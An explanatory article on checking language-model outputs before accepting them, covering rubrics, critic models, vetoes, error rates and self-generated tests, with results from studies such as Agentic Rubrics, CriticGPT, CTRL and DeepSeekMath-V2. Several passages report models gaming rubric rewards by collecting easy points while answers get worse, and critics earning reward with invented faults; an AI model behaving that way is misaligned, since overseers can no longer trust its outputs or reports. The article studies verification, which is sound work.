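# Checking language model outputs before accepting them: rubrics, critics and self-generated tests

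## What an acceptance check decides

An acceptance check is a procedure for deciding whether to rely on a language model's output. Language models write incorrect answers, reports and computer programs as fluently as correct ones. When a model works as an agent, searching the web or using other tools over dozens of steps, a mistake at any step can make the result wrong without being visible in the final text. People can check a few such results by hand but not thousands, so developers have built automatic checks, many of which use language models themselves.

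Suppose a user asks a model for a researcher's earliest publication, and the model returns a title and the year 2009. In *Inference-Time Scaling of Verification*, Wan, Fang and colleagues (2026) use this kind of question to show how research agents give inaccurate answers when they rely on incomplete secondary sources. A profile page that lists only selected papers could cause this error.

The generator is the model that writes the answer. A candidate is an answer that has not yet been accepted. The checker, which research papers usually call a "verifier", judges the candidate. It can be a person, a set of tests, a different model, or the same model with different instructions.

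### What a checker has to go on

Checkers differ most in the evidence they use. A rubric is a written list of criteria. A judge, usually a language model, reads the candidate output and checks whether it meets each criterion, for example whether it gives both a title and a year and names a source. A critic is a model that reads the candidate again to look for specific faults, such as relying on a profile page as the only source. A checker with a search engine or a library catalogue can compare a particular claim with an outside record. If the candidate is a program, a checker can run it and observe its output for particular inputs.

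The 2009 answer could satisfy every criterion on a sensible rubric and still be wrong by six years. A judge or critic that sees only the text can check the answer only against what its model learned in training, which may not include an obscure conference paper from 2003. A catalogue search is more likely to find that paper.

An acceptance check's decision also depends on how much of the generator's work the checker is given. *Trust but Verify! A Survey on Verification Design for Test-time Scaling* (V, Rathee and Anand, 2025) distinguishes outcome verification, which covers only the final answer, from process verification, which covers the steps that led to it. In the running example, an outcome check covers only a title and a year, while a process check also covers the visit to the profile page, where the mistake happened.

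### Selection, gates and retry loops

A checker's score can serve different purposes. In selection, also called best-of-N, the generator produces several candidates and the system returns the one with the highest score. A gate lets the checker reject a candidate. The system may then return no answer, or escalate the case to a stronger checker or a person. In a retry loop, the generator receives the checker's objections and tries again. The loop normally includes a gate to decide when an answer is good enough to stop.

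DeepVerifier, which Wan and colleagues built for research answers, uses a score out of 4 to decide whether to try again. An answer that scores 1 or 2 goes back with instructions for another attempt, and a score of 3 or 4 ends the process. *CoSPlay* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) instead describes a system that selects among programs. A model writes both the programs and the tests, and the system returns the program that passes the most tests, even if it passes only a few.

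A candidate that wins a selection has only beaten the other candidates. If the generator runs eight times and finds the same incomplete profile page each time, all eight answers are wrong, including the one that scores best. On hard questions, it is common for every candidate to be wrong. Zeng, He and colleagues (2025), in *Pushing Test-Time Scaling Limits of Deep Search with Asymmetric Verification*, ran the model GLM-4.5 up to 32 times on each of 100 questions from BrowseComp, a benchmark of facts that are very hard to find on the web. At least one attempt was right for 67% of the questions. For the other third, a selector that had to return one of the attempts would have returned a wrong answer even with perfect judgement.

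Having a correct answer among the candidates also doesn't guarantee that it will be selected. K2, another model in the same experiments, produced at least one correct answer in 16 attempts on about 34% of the questions, but a majority vote over those attempts picked the correct answer on only about 12%.

Adding a "none of these" option helps only if the decision rule selects it readily enough. *When the Right Answer Is Missing* (2026) studies this with menus of three candidate answers, some of which contain no correct answer. The ordinary rule chooses the most probable option, including "none". The paper replaces it with a two-stage rule that rejects the whole menu if the probability of "none" reaches a set threshold, and otherwise chooses the most probable candidate. This rule can reject a menu even when "none" is not the most probable option. Adjusting the threshold changes how readily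 the system rejects menus without changing how it ranks the candidates.

### Two ways of being wrong

A gate can accept a wrong candidate, which is a false acceptance, or reject a correct one, which is a false rejection. Counting these errors requires ground truth, a trusted label or test that determines whether each candidate is correct. In a hypothetical set of 100 answers to questions like the one about the earliest publication, 90 are correct.

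| | Correct candidates | Wrong candidates | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checker accepts | 81 | 2 | 83 |
| Checker rejects | 9 | 8 | 17 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

The false acceptance rate is the share of wrong candidates that the checker accepts, here 2 of 10, or 20%. The false rejection rate is the share of correct candidates that it rejects, 9 of 90, or 10%. Accepted accuracy is the share of accepted candidates that are correct, 81 of 83, or about 98%. Accepted accuracy is the figure that matters to a user who sees only accepted answers. It is easy to confuse with the false acceptance rate, which is a share of the wrong candidates, not of the accepted ones. Here the checker accepts 20% of the wrong answers, and these make up about 2.4% of what the user receives.

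A checker that accepts everything would be right about all 90 correct answers and wrong about the other 10, so it would be 90% accurate. The checker in the table is right 89 times (81 plus 8). The useless checker scores higher because most of the candidates were correct. *Balanced Accuracy* (2025) makes this objection to using accuracy to choose judges, especially for safety evaluations, where one class is often rare. Balanced accuracy averages the share of correct candidates accepted and the share of wrong candidates rejected. It is 85% for the checker in the table and 50% for the one that accepts everything, which is no better than a coin toss.

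Real judges have come close to accepting everything. In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) had 14 language models judge model-written feedback on 366 faulty programs by high-school students, and compared the verdicts with those of human experts. Most of the judges accepted more than 96% of the valid feedback but typically rejected less than 25% of the invalid feedback. High overall accuracy hid this problem because only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid. A judge at exactly 96% and 25% would be right on about 91% of the items, while accepting everything would be right on 92.5%. Filtering with that judge would raise the share of accepted feedback that is valid from 92.5% to about 94%. The study covers one task and models from 2025 or earlier, so the exact rates may not carry over to current judges, but high overall accuracy will hide the same problem wherever wrong candidates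 are rare.

Accepted accuracy also depends on how hard the questions are. Suppose the two error rates stay the same, but the questions are harder and only 10 of 100 candidates are correct. The checker then accepts 9 correct answers and 18 wrong ones, and accepted accuracy falls from 98% to 33%.

The share of candidates that pass cannot replace any of these figures. It was 83% on the easy questions, where the generator's true accuracy was 90%, and 27% on the hard ones, where its true accuracy was 10%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) derives the general pattern, in which a judge's errors tend to lead to overestimates of a weak generator's accuracy and underestimates of a strong one's.

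Drawing more candidates does not repair a weak gate. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, works out what happens when a system draws N candidates for one question, submits one of the accepted ones at random, and abstains if the checker accepts none. Let *a* be the probability that a single candidate is both correct and accepted, and *s* the probability that it is accepted, rightly or wrongly. The probability of submitting a correct answer is then

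$$S_N = \frac{a}{s}\left(1-(1-s)^N\right).$$

The bracket is the chance that the checker accepts at least one candidate, and it approaches 1 as N grows. The fraction *a*/*s* is the accepted accuracy for that question and does not depend on N. For a question as hard as those in the last example, *a* is 0.09 and *s* is 0.27. After ten draws, the system has a 96% chance of having an answer to submit but only a 32% chance of submitting a correct one, and more draws cannot raise that above one third. The formula assumes that attempts at the same question are independent. A retry loop with feedback breaks that assumption, and good feedback improves the results, but a loop that stops at the first acceptance still gives a lenient checker more chances to accept a wrong answer.

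### When checking is easier than producing

Using one fallible model to check another makes sense largely because some tasks are much easier to verify than to solve. Wei calls this the asymmetry of verification in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*. For example, a sudoku that takes a long time to solve takes only moments to check.

BrowseComp-style questions work the same way. Zeng and colleagues quote one whose answer is a video game released in 1992, in a series whose first game appeared in a well-known record book and whose fifth was the first with a Chinese dub. Finding the game means searching a huge space, but a checker given a title only has to look up each condition. GLM-4.5 made about 75 search calls to answer a BrowseComp question and 18 to check an answer. On GAIA, a benchmark of more general assistant tasks, it made 17 calls to solve a task and 11 to check an answer,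 while K2 made almost as many calls to check (5.8) as to solve (6.2). These counts measure effort and don't show how often the checks are correct.

*Hard2Verify* (2025) directly compares how often models are right when writing difficult mathematical proofs and when checking them. Three models checked their own proofs step by step, and each agreed with human annotators on a larger share of steps than it had got right. This is encouraging but easier to achieve than it sounds, because a checker that called every step correct would agree with the annotators on exactly the share of steps that were correct. The higher agreement means that each model rejected more incorrect steps than correct ones.

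Checking an output can also take as much work as producing it, or more. Wei's examples include the sum of two 900-digit numbers, which takes about as much work to check as to compute, and an essay, whose claims may take longer to fact-check than the essay took to write. Software security is even harder to check. Zeng and colleagues point out that writing code may be fairly straightforward, while rigorously showing that it has no vulnerabilities can take a full audit or a formal proof.

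The earliest-publication question contains both situations. One lookup can settle whether the researcher published that title in 2009. Confirming that it was the *earliest* publication means repeating the search more thoroughly than the generator did, because the claim covers everything the researcher ever published. A single older paper would refute it, so a checker for such answers should look for a counterexample. Acceptance then means that the checker found none, and how strongly this supports the answer depends on how thorough the search was.

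A designer can create some of the asymmetry between generating and checking by choosing what to ask the checker. When Wan and colleagues removed the part of DeepVerifier that breaks a check into narrow questions, the checking agent tended to solve the entire task again and was open to the same reasoning errors as the original agent. *Apodex 1.1* (2026) describes a system of cooperating agents in which the checker receives one claim, the evidence for it and the requirement it has to meet. Because the advantage comes from the smaller task, the checker need not be a larger model than the generator.

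### Which parts the model may have written itself

Wei notes that preparing an answer key or a good set of tests in advance can make checking even easier, because almost anyone can then check a solution quickly. How much this helps depends on whether the key or tests are correct, and in many automatic checks a model writes them. Part of a check is self-generated when the generator, or another copy of the same model, wrote it without labels from people or any outside source.

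A model can supply the criteria, the expected answer or the verdict, separately or together. For the publication question, it might write the criterion that an answer must cite the researcher's own list of papers, work out which year the answer should give, or read the candidate and judge it correct. In CoSPlay, the model writes test inputs and expected outputs, and keeps a test when its repeated attempts at the answer mostly agree. Running the program then shows whether its output matches the expected one. This comparison is mechanical, but Hu and colleagues warn that the expected output may be wrong, or may agree with a faulty program. In DeepVerifier, a model writes the questions and gives the final score, but the evidence comes from the web.

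Outside evidence helps only if it differs from the evidence that misled the generator. If a profile page led the generator to the wrong year, 2009, a copy of the model that uses the same page to work out the expected year will also get 2009, and the wrong answer will pass the check.

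## Writing a rubric that can be checked

A rubric replaces one broad judgement about a candidate with several narrow ones. For the earliest-publication question, "the answer cites a source that covers the researcher's whole career" is easier to check than "the answer is well researched", because the judge doesn't have to decide what good research would look like. *RubricArmor* (2026), which describes a way to repair faulty rubrics, lists three properties of a usable criterion: it covers a single requirement, it contains every fact the judge needs and a clear boundary between pass and fail, and it doesn't overlap with the other criteria.

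Someone designing a rubric has to choose where the criteria come from, whether the judge gives a yes-or-no answer or a grade, how much each criterion counts, and how to turn the scores into a decision.

### Where the criteria come from

The easiest way to get criteria is to have a model read the task and write them, but these criteria tend to be vague. *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues, 2026) compared criteria that a model wrote from a bug report alone with criteria it wrote after searching the program's code. For one bug in a parser, a criterion written from the report alone was that a fix should target the "code paths handling relational operators". A criterion written after searching the code was that the fix should add a method called `visit_Compare` to a particular class. A judge can check the second criterion just by reading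 the proposed change, but might wrongly reject a correct fix that doesn't add that method.

Rubric criteria can also come from known failures. *KWBench* (2026), a benchmark of professional tasks, ties each mandatory criterion to a specific failure and its consequence. One criterion rules out 360-degree feedback in a plan for managing an employee who may take legal action, because the employee could argue that the peer reviews reflect personal bias. DeepVerifier also starts from a list of the ways research agents go wrong.

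Experts can also write criteria, as physicians did for HealthBench, OpenAI's collection of health conversations, where each rubric fits one conversation. Dhole (2026), in *RubricRAG*, found that language-model judges picked the better of two answers more often with these specific rubrics than with a few general headings such as accuracy and completeness. Both answers often satisfied the general criteria, so they tied. The test was fairly easy because a model had written the worse answers by following rubrics for unrelated questions.

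Experts can't write a new rubric for every question, so Dhole's method, RubricRAG, has a model write one based on examples. It finds the 20 most similar questions in a collection with physician-written rubrics and shows the model those rubrics first. Compared with giving the model no examples, this reduced the share of the physicians' criteria with no close match in the model's rubric from 56% to 41%. The share of the model's criteria that matched nothing the physicians wrote fell from 56% to 42%.

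In one of the questions, a woman in labour at a rural health post with no surgery unit asked what to do if there were complications. Without examples, the model wrote criteria about arranging a transfer and recognising danger signs. With examples, it also covered monitoring, hydration and preparing for transport during the wait. Neither version included the physicians' criterion about raising the hips if the umbilical cord comes out first. The version with examples also counted the same advice more than once, because several items rewarded urgent transfer or penalised its absence.

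Dhole also scored answers with the model-written and the physicians' rubrics and measured how well the rankings agreed. The rank correlation was 0.43 with no examples, 0.47 with randomly chosen examples and 0.50 with similar ones. It rose to 0.55 when the model wrote the rubric without first producing a chain of reasoning. The rankings still differed considerably from those based on the physicians' rubrics.

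Strong answers to the same question can also suggest criteria. *RubricHub* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) built about 110,000 rubrics in three stages. A model first writes criteria using a reference answer and a set of drafting principles. The system then merges rubrics from several models to fill in what any one of them missed. Finally, a model compares two high-scoring answers and adds stricter criteria that distinguish them. For example, "Is the code correct?" might become a requirement to handle a particular edge case within a set running time.

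Li and colleagues tested the stages by training the same model with rubrics from each version of the process. Its HealthBench score was 60.9 when a single model wrote the rubrics directly, 63.8 with the reference answer and principles, 65.0 after merging and 66.2 with the stricter criteria. The gains show that the rubrics became better training signals, which is indirect evidence that each criterion was right.

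The stricter criteria also suit ranking better than acceptance, because a feature that separates an exceptional answer from an excellent one may be something an acceptable answer doesn't need. *DoGBench* (2026), a benchmark for software documentation, guards against this. Its rubric-writing agents also compare candidates to find possible criteria, but they investigate each difference and make it a criterion only if separate evidence shows that it matters to the reader.

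### Scoring each item

The simplest judge answers yes or no for each item, while a graded judge can give partial credit. In *An Inspectable LLM Council for Multi-Model Research Answer Aggregation* (2026), for example, the judge gives each item a whole-number score, which the system multiplies by the item's weight. A score of 4 on an item of weight 10 and a score of 2 on an item of weight 5 add up to 50 points. But a graded rubric has to define the boundary between each score and the next. Splitting a large requirement into several yes/no items also gives partial credit, and each item needs only one boundary.

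Some systems use the judge's probability of answering "yes" as a continuous score. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) shows that criteria with equal weights can then have unequal effects. If meeting one criterion moves the judge's score from 0.1 to 0.9, and meeting another moves it from 0.4 to 0.6, the first has four times the effect of the second. Yes/no scores remove this distortion, but they can hide differences in reliability. *Rubric Judgments Lack Uncertainty* (2026) points out that a judge can tell almost with certainty whether an output meets a length limit, while tone is much harder to judge, and equal weights ignore this difference.

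Weights are usually small whole numbers. *MoReBench* (2025), a benchmark of moral reasoning, uses a scale from −3 to +3. A response that lacks something weighted +3 is fundamentally flawed, and an error weighted −3 is severe enough to make the response harmful or invalid.

Negative weights are easy to get wrong. In Dhole's scoring, an answer collects the points of every criterion it meets, so a criterion with negative points has to describe a fault. The rubric that the model wrote without examples for the woman in labour has five positive items worth 17 points in total, but its five negative items, worth −17 in total, describe *good* behaviour, such as avoiding a definitive diagnosis without an examination. If the judge applies these literally, an answer that does everything right scores 17 − 17 = 0. Dhole attributes the weakness of such rubrics to generic criteria, but reversed signs may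 also help explain why answers averaged −0.035 under them and 0.366 under the physicians' rubrics. Scoring an answer known to be good before using the rubric would expose the mistake.

RubricHub instructed the model to word penalties as faults, but training on rubrics that included them still gave a lower HealthBench score (63.2) than training with positive items alone (66.2). Li and colleagues attribute the difference to the judge's low accuracy on negative criteria. A requirement that can be worded either way is therefore safer as a positive item ("states the correct year") than as a penalty ("fails to state the correct year").

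### Agentic Rubrics

Raghavendra and colleagues, at the company Scale AI, built a complete system for checking patches, which are proposed changes to a program's code. An agent first explores the code repository and writes a rubric without trying to fix the problem itself. Its criteria fall under four headings, which the paper calls axes:

- **File change:** the edits are small and in the right place.
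- **Spec alignment:** the patch does what the problem description asks.
- **Integrity:** the patch doesn't weaken existing tests or make unrelated changes.
- **Runtime:** the code should behave as intended when it runs.

Each item has a weight of 1 (nice to have), 2 (important) or 3 (must have). A judge then reads the problem, the patch and the rubric, and gives each item a 0 or a 1 without running any code. If item *i* has weight $w_i$ and score $s_i$, the patch's score is the weighted share of items it meets:

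$$S = \frac{\sum_i w_i s_i}{\sum_i w_i}.$$

The main experiment used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from open-source projects, with hidden tests that check whether a patch works. Two models, Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B and Qwen3-32B, each produced 16 candidate patches per problem. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the rubrics, GPT-5 judged the patches, and the system returned the highest-scoring one. The table shows the percentage of problems where the chosen patch passed the hidden tests.

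| How the system chose one of 16 patches | Qwen3-Coder | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 39.6 | 22.6 |
| Most similar to the other patches | 47.6 | 33.2 |
| Tests written by a model | 49.0 | 33.6 |
| Most similar to a model-written reference patch | 49.6 | 35.0 |
| Patch classifier (a model predicts whether the patch is correct) | 50.2 | 37.1 |
| Agentic Rubrics | 54.2 | 40.6 |
| Oracle (chosen with the hidden tests) | 65.6 | 51.4 |

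For both models, the rubrics closed more than half of the gap between random choice and the oracle. They beat the patch classifier by a smaller margin, 4.0 and 3.5 points. The paper reports the 54.2% figure with an error margin of 2.2 points, about one standard error for 500 problems. The size of the lead over the classifier is therefore uncertain, though less so than two separate error margins would suggest, because both methods chose from the same patches.

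On 172 of the 500 problems (34.4%), none of Qwen3-Coder's 16 patches passed the hidden tests. The system still returned a patch for each of these problems, which make up about three quarters of the 229 where the chosen patch failed.

Rubric scores separated good patches from bad ones. The paper reports a ROC-AUC of 0.886 for Qwen3-32B's patches, meaning that a randomly chosen passing patch would score higher than a randomly chosen failing one about 89% of the time. This figure appears to pool patches from different problems, so it may partly reflect easy problems on which most patches pass and score well. Selecting a patch requires ranking patches for the same problem. Gerek, Zahorulko and colleagues (2026), in *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents*, measured this directly by scoring 7,291 patches from fifteen coding systems with their own version of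 the method. They found an average ROC-AUC of 0.826 within each problem.

Exploring the repository helped, though unevenly. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote rubrics from the problem description alone, the success rate for Qwen3-32B's patches fell by 4.0 points to 36.6%, slightly below that of the patch classifier, which needs no rubric. The rate for Qwen3-Coder's patches fell by 1.4 points, which is less than the margin of error.

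The model that wrote the rubric mattered more than the model that applied it. Replacing GPT-5 with the smaller GPT-5-mini as judge lowered the result for Qwen3-Coder's patches from 54.2% to 52.6%. When Qwen3-Coder wrote the rubrics for its own patches, with GPT-5 still judging, the result was about 45%, which is worse than picking the patch most similar to the others. Some of this loss may come from rubric files the system couldn't read, because it then scored every patch 0.

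Writing a rubric cost about 25 cents per problem, and scoring each patch with it cost about a third of a cent.

### Weighted sums and vetoes

A weighted sum lets a patch make up for a serious failure with minor successes. Suppose a rubric for a program that crashes when it saves a file has 17 items, with a total weight of 34. One must-have item, with a weight of 3, requires that saving no longer causes a crash. Patch A still crashes but meets every other item:

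$$S_A = \frac{34-3}{34} \approx 0.91.$$

Patch B fixes the crash but misses two items of weight 2, because it changes an unrelated function and adds an unnecessary import. It scores 30/34, or about 0.88. A system that returns the highest-scoring patch would choose the one that still crashes.

*The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (2026) recommends checking for this by calculating how much of the score a candidate keeps when it fails an essential requirement and meets all the others. Here it keeps 91%. Raising the crash item's weight is a clumsy fix, because the other items weigh 31 in total and the crash item would need a weight of at least 14 for its failure alone to bring the score below 0.7.

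A veto deals with the problem directly. If *M* is the set of must-have items, the score becomes

$$S_{\text{veto}} = S \times \prod_{i \in M} s_i.$$

The product is 1 if the patch meets every must-have item and 0 if it misses any. Patch A now scores 0 and Patch B still scores 0.88. If every one of the 16 patches misses at least one must-have item, they all score 0, which is a reason for the system to return nothing.

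*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) provides direct evidence that weighted sums reward the wrong things. It edited answers to 300 clinical cases and measured how the rubric scores changed. Naming a relevant item without analysing it raised the score by 7.3 points. Deleting the answer's key recommendation lowered it by only 0.9 points, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it.

Training a model on such scores makes the problem worse. In the paper, Qwen3-4B was trained on health questions with a weighted sum as the reward. Its score on criteria of the kind used in training rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on a separate set of physician-written criteria, about whether the answer got the main decision right, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Grouping the training criteria, and giving credit for a group only if the answer met every item in it, recovered about a third of the loss. The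 paper's full method also cancels a group's credit if the answer makes a named mistake, such as delaying urgent care. With that method the model scored 36.8, still well below its score before training.

Choosing among 16 patches puts much less pressure on a rubric than training does, because no model is learning to collect easy points. Faulty patches can still earn those points, though. In Raghavendra and colleagues' results, patches that failed the hidden tests often scored well on integrity, which a patch can do by leaving the rest of the code alone.

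With a veto, a single wrong verdict can reject a correct patch. Suppose a rubric has five must-have items and the judge wrongly fails a correct patch on each item 5% of the time. If these errors are independent, a correct patch passes all five with probability $0.95^5$, or about 77%, so the veto rejects about 23% of correct patches. Under a weighted sum, one such error would lower a patch's score by 3 points out of 34.

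Several systems soften the rule. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) uses graded items, with a veto that sets the total to zero if one essential item clearly fails or two or more are only partly met. *PPT-Eval* (2026), a benchmark of PowerPoint tasks, found that a strict veto often gave no credit for partial progress, so it gives proportional credit for critical items and limits how much failures on minor items can subtract. That makes sense for measuring progress, but an acceptance check has to reject a patch if the file still crashes on saving, even if the patch is a large improvement.

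### Criteria that reject correct work

Vetoes are especially dangerous when a criterion is over-specified, meaning it requires one particular solution where others would work. In one of Raghavendra and colleagues' examples, the plotting library Matplotlib crashed when saving a figure that contained a smaller inset plot. One patch stopped the crash by giving the inset a size of zero, and it passed the hidden tests. The rubric caught this fault because it included items about keeping the inset's position and size. But it also included an over-specified item, which required the patch to set a variable called `self.figure` before a particular function call. A patch that solved the problem another way would fail that item even if it worked.

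To find out how common each kind was, the paper audited 100 problems. It classified the rubric items failed by patches that passed the hidden tests but scored below 0.7 on the rubric. It counted 54% of these failures as useful, mostly because the patch had missed the root cause or an edge case. The other 46% were not useful, for reasons that included over-specified fixes and duplicate items. GPT-5 assigned these labels and was also the judge that had marked the items as failed, so it may have been biased towards its own judgments. Human reviewers still need to confirm the 54% figure.

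The hidden tests aren't a perfect standard either. Gerek and colleagues cite an OpenAI audit of difficult SWE-bench Verified problems, which found tests that enforce details missing from the task description and so reject valid solutions. When a rubric and a test disagree, either may be over-specified.

The original developers' patches all pass the hidden tests, but they averaged only 0.82 on the rubrics that Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote. Patch A would score higher than that, even though it still crashes. The developers' patches lost points most consistently on file change, where the rubrics were sometimes too specific about where the edit should go.

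For the same reason, a fixed pass mark is hard to interpret. Gerek and colleagues stress that a score of 0.8 is an estimate that the patch meets 80% of the rubric's weighted requirements, not an 80% chance that it will pass the tests. Another rubric for the same task might contain different requirements. The meaning of a pass mark also depends on how difficult the criteria are. RubricHub's rubrics are demanding enough that even a model as large as Qwen3-235B averaged about 0.6. When Li and colleagues used them to select training examples, they set the pass mark at 0.6 and discarded any question for which no answer scored higher.

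Rubric writers can screen out many over-specified criteria in advance. *Rubricon* (2026) tells its model to check whether an answer that takes a valid alternative route could fail the criterion, and if so, to drop the criterion or reword it to allow the alternatives. Gerek and colleagues tell their rubric-writing agent that any correct implementation must be able to satisfy every item, and they give the lowest weight to extras such as new tests or changelog entries. Even so, among patches that passed the hidden tests, those that resembled the original developers' solution scored higher, and the difference was again largest on file change.

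Instructions alone therefore don't remove the bias, and a rubric needs testing on real attempts. *RubricCraft* (2026) notes that most evaluation systems write a rubric once and then treat it as correct, whereas its own method tests the rubric against attempts at the task and repairs it. Correct solutions that work in different ways are the most useful attempts for finding over-specified criteria. If one of them fails a must-have item, the item probably describes a particular solution, and failing it should no longer be enough to reject an attempt.

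## Using a critic model, and giving it something to inspect

A rubric covers only the requirements its author thought of, but a critic can raise a problem that no criterion mentions. A critic's objection is also easier to check than a score. A score of 2 out of 4 for the earliest-publication answer doesn't show whether the checker is right, but if a critic objects that the answer relies on a page headed "Selected publications", anyone can open the page and look.

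Checking an objection is also easier than producing one. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) point out in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* that verifying a bug in a program is easier than finding it.

### From objection to verdict

A critic needs at least the question and the candidate. A designer can also give it scoring instructions, test results or the files the generator produced.

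The critic should return objections that someone else can check. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes CriticGPT, a critic that attaches each comment to a quoted passage from the answer. In one case, a user asked for a function that opens files only inside a directory called `/safedir`. The program checked whether the file's path began with that name. CriticGPT quoted the check and pointed out that a directory with a similar name would get past it. A reader can confirm this by trying a path such as `/safedir2/notes.txt`.

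To turn a list of objections into a verdict, a critic has to weigh them, because some faults matter more than others. The critic in *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) scores mathematical proofs by a fixed rule: 0 for a fatal error or severe omission, 0.5 for sound logic with minor errors or missing details, and 1 for a complete and rigorous proof.

The critic also has to be able to report that it found no flaws. Saunders and colleagues made their model write a critique even when the answer was perfect, so an objection was weak evidence of a flaw. They also trained the model to answer yes or no to whether an answer contained any flaws and whether a given critique was valid and helpful. The second question checks the critic. A person or another model can also answer it, as can a program that runs the code for some objections.

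### Faults found and faults invented

Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI used a critic model to help people evaluate summaries. People who saw its critiques found about 50% more flaws than people working alone. The study also compared models' ability to tell good answers from bad ones with their ability to name the faults, and found no clear sign that the second was catching up as models grew. A model may therefore have information about a flaw without stating it, which makes a critique that lists no faults weaker evidence that the answer is sound.

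Two years later, McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI applied the idea to code. They paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into model-written programs and describe each one, so that the location of each bug was known. The contractors then rated critiques of the altered programs, and the team trained CriticGPT, a GPT-4 model, to write critiques that would get high ratings. CriticGPT caught many more of the inserted bugs than contractors did reviewing the code themselves, although the contractors had a median of five years' Python experience and spent around 50 minutes on each program.

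It also reported bugs that didn't exist. Longer critiques caught more real problems, but they were more likely to include invented faults and trivial complaints. McAleese and colleagues made this trade-off adjustable by generating 28 critiques of each program and choosing the one with the highest value of

$$r + \lambda h,$$

where *r* is a trained model's estimate of how highly people would rate the critique, *h* is the number of passages it quotes, and $\lambda$ is a setting. Raising $\lambda$ favours critiques with more objections. The standard setting produced about four quoted passages per critique.

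Contractors who started from CriticGPT's comments often deleted some of them. Together, the contractors and CriticGPT caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone and reported fewer invented ones.

If a critic reports a fault that doesn't exist, an acceptance check can reject a correct output. A retry loop can do more damage, because the generator may break the correct output while trying to fix it.

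### Rewarding a critic when its advice works

CriticGPT's training depended on people rating critiques. Xie, Chen and colleagues replaced the ratings with tests in *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning* (2025). Their method, CTRL, uses reinforcement learning, which trains a model by scoring its outputs and making high-scoring ones more likely. The critic reads a programming problem and a program, then writes an analysis, suggested changes and a verdict of correct or incorrect. A separate generator revises the program using the critique. The critic receives a reward of 1 if the revised program passes every test and 0 otherwise. The tests are available only during training.

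The table gives results on CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems, with Qwen2.5-Coder as the generator. Each figure is a percentage of all the problems.

| Critic | Correct after revision | Wrong programs fixed | Correct programs broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.88 | – | – |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, untrained | 8.36 | 2.30 | 1.82 |
| GPT-4o | 10.67 | 4.85 | 2.06 |
| Trained on example critiques only | 8.36 | 3.52 | 3.03 |
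| CTRL | 11.76 | 4.73 | 0.85 |
| CTRL, five rounds | 16.24 | 9.21 | 0.85 |
| Untrained, but shown test results | 11.76 | 3.88 | 0.00 |

CTRL fixed about as many programs as GPT-4o did, and its advantage came from breaking fewer. Only 7.88% of the programs were correct to begin with. The untrained critic's revisions broke about 23% of those, and CTRL's broke about 11%.

A critic can get better at judging programs without giving more useful advice. In CTRL's first training stage, the critic learned from example critiques that a model had written with hints from test results. Its score for distinguishing passing programs from failing ones rose from 61.2 to 68.6, close to the 69.1 it reached by the end of training, but programs revised using its critiques were no better than those revised using the untrained critic's.

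Whether revision helps at all depends on how many candidates are already correct. Xie and colleagues describe a critic by two probabilities: *c*, that a correct program stays correct after revision, and *f*, that a wrong one becomes correct. If a share *p* of programs is correct before a round of revision, the share afterwards is

$$p' = pc + (1-p)f.$$

This is an improvement only if *p* is below $f/(1-c+f)$. That limit is one third for a weak critic in their simulations (*c* = 0.7, *f* = 0.15) and three quarters for a strong one (*c* = 0.9, *f* = 0.3). Above the limit, revision breaks more programs than it fixes.

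The same thing happened on MBPP+, a set of easier problems. The generator solved 77.8% of them without help. After five rounds with GPT-4o as critic, it solved 74.6%, because the revisions fixed 4.3% of the programs and broke 7.6%. After five rounds with CTRL as critic, it solved 78.7%.

CTRL's reward doesn't depend on whether the named fault exists, so a mistaken objection that prompts the generator to start again earns full reward if the new program passes. Revisions under CTRL did change more of the code than revisions under the untrained critic, with an average similarity to the original of 0.31 compared with 0.48. Critiques trained this way are useful in a retry loop, but a person reading one can't assume its objections are true.

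### A second check on the critic

Shao and colleagues, at the Chinese company DeepSeek, addressed this problem directly. They first trained a critic on proofs that mathematicians had scored 0, 0.5 or 1. The closer the critic's score was to the experts' score, the higher its reward. If *s* is the experts' score and *s′* is the critic's, the reward was

$$R_{\text{score}} = 1 - |s' - s|.$$

This rewards a correct score even if the reason for it is false. A critic could give a flawed proof a score of 0, as the experts had, while describing an error that the proof didn't contain.

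The remedy was a second model, the meta-verifier, which reads the problem, the proof and the critique. It decides whether the faults named in the critique exist and whether they justify the score. Shao and colleagues trained it on critiques that experts had rated, then multiplied its own rating, $R_{\text{meta}}$, into the critic's reward:

$$R = R_{\text{format}} \times R_{\text{score}} \times R_{\text{meta}}.$$

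$R_{\text{format}}$ is 1 if the critique follows the required layout and 0 otherwise. Suppose the experts scored a proof 0. A critic that also scores it 0, but names only invented faults, now has $R_{\text{score}} = 1$ and $R_{\text{meta}} = 0$, so its total reward is 0.

The average quality of the critiques rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the accuracy of the scores stayed the same. The meta-verifier that produced these quality ratings had also supplied the training reward, so an independent reader might see a smaller improvement.

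The meta-verifier doesn't check for errors that the critic missed. Its instructions are to treat a critique that reports no errors as reasonable, "even if there are obvious errors" in the proof. During training, the experts' scores compensate for this, because a critic that gives a score of 1 to a fatally flawed proof gets $R_{\text{score}} = 0$. On new proofs without expert scores, the meta-verifier alone can't reveal a missed error.

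Shao and colleagues critique each proof many times because a single critique can miss errors. In their most intensive search, the system starts with 64 proofs of a problem and writes 64 critiques of each. It uses the critiques to revise the best proofs for up to 16 rounds, and stops early if a proof passes all 64 critiques.

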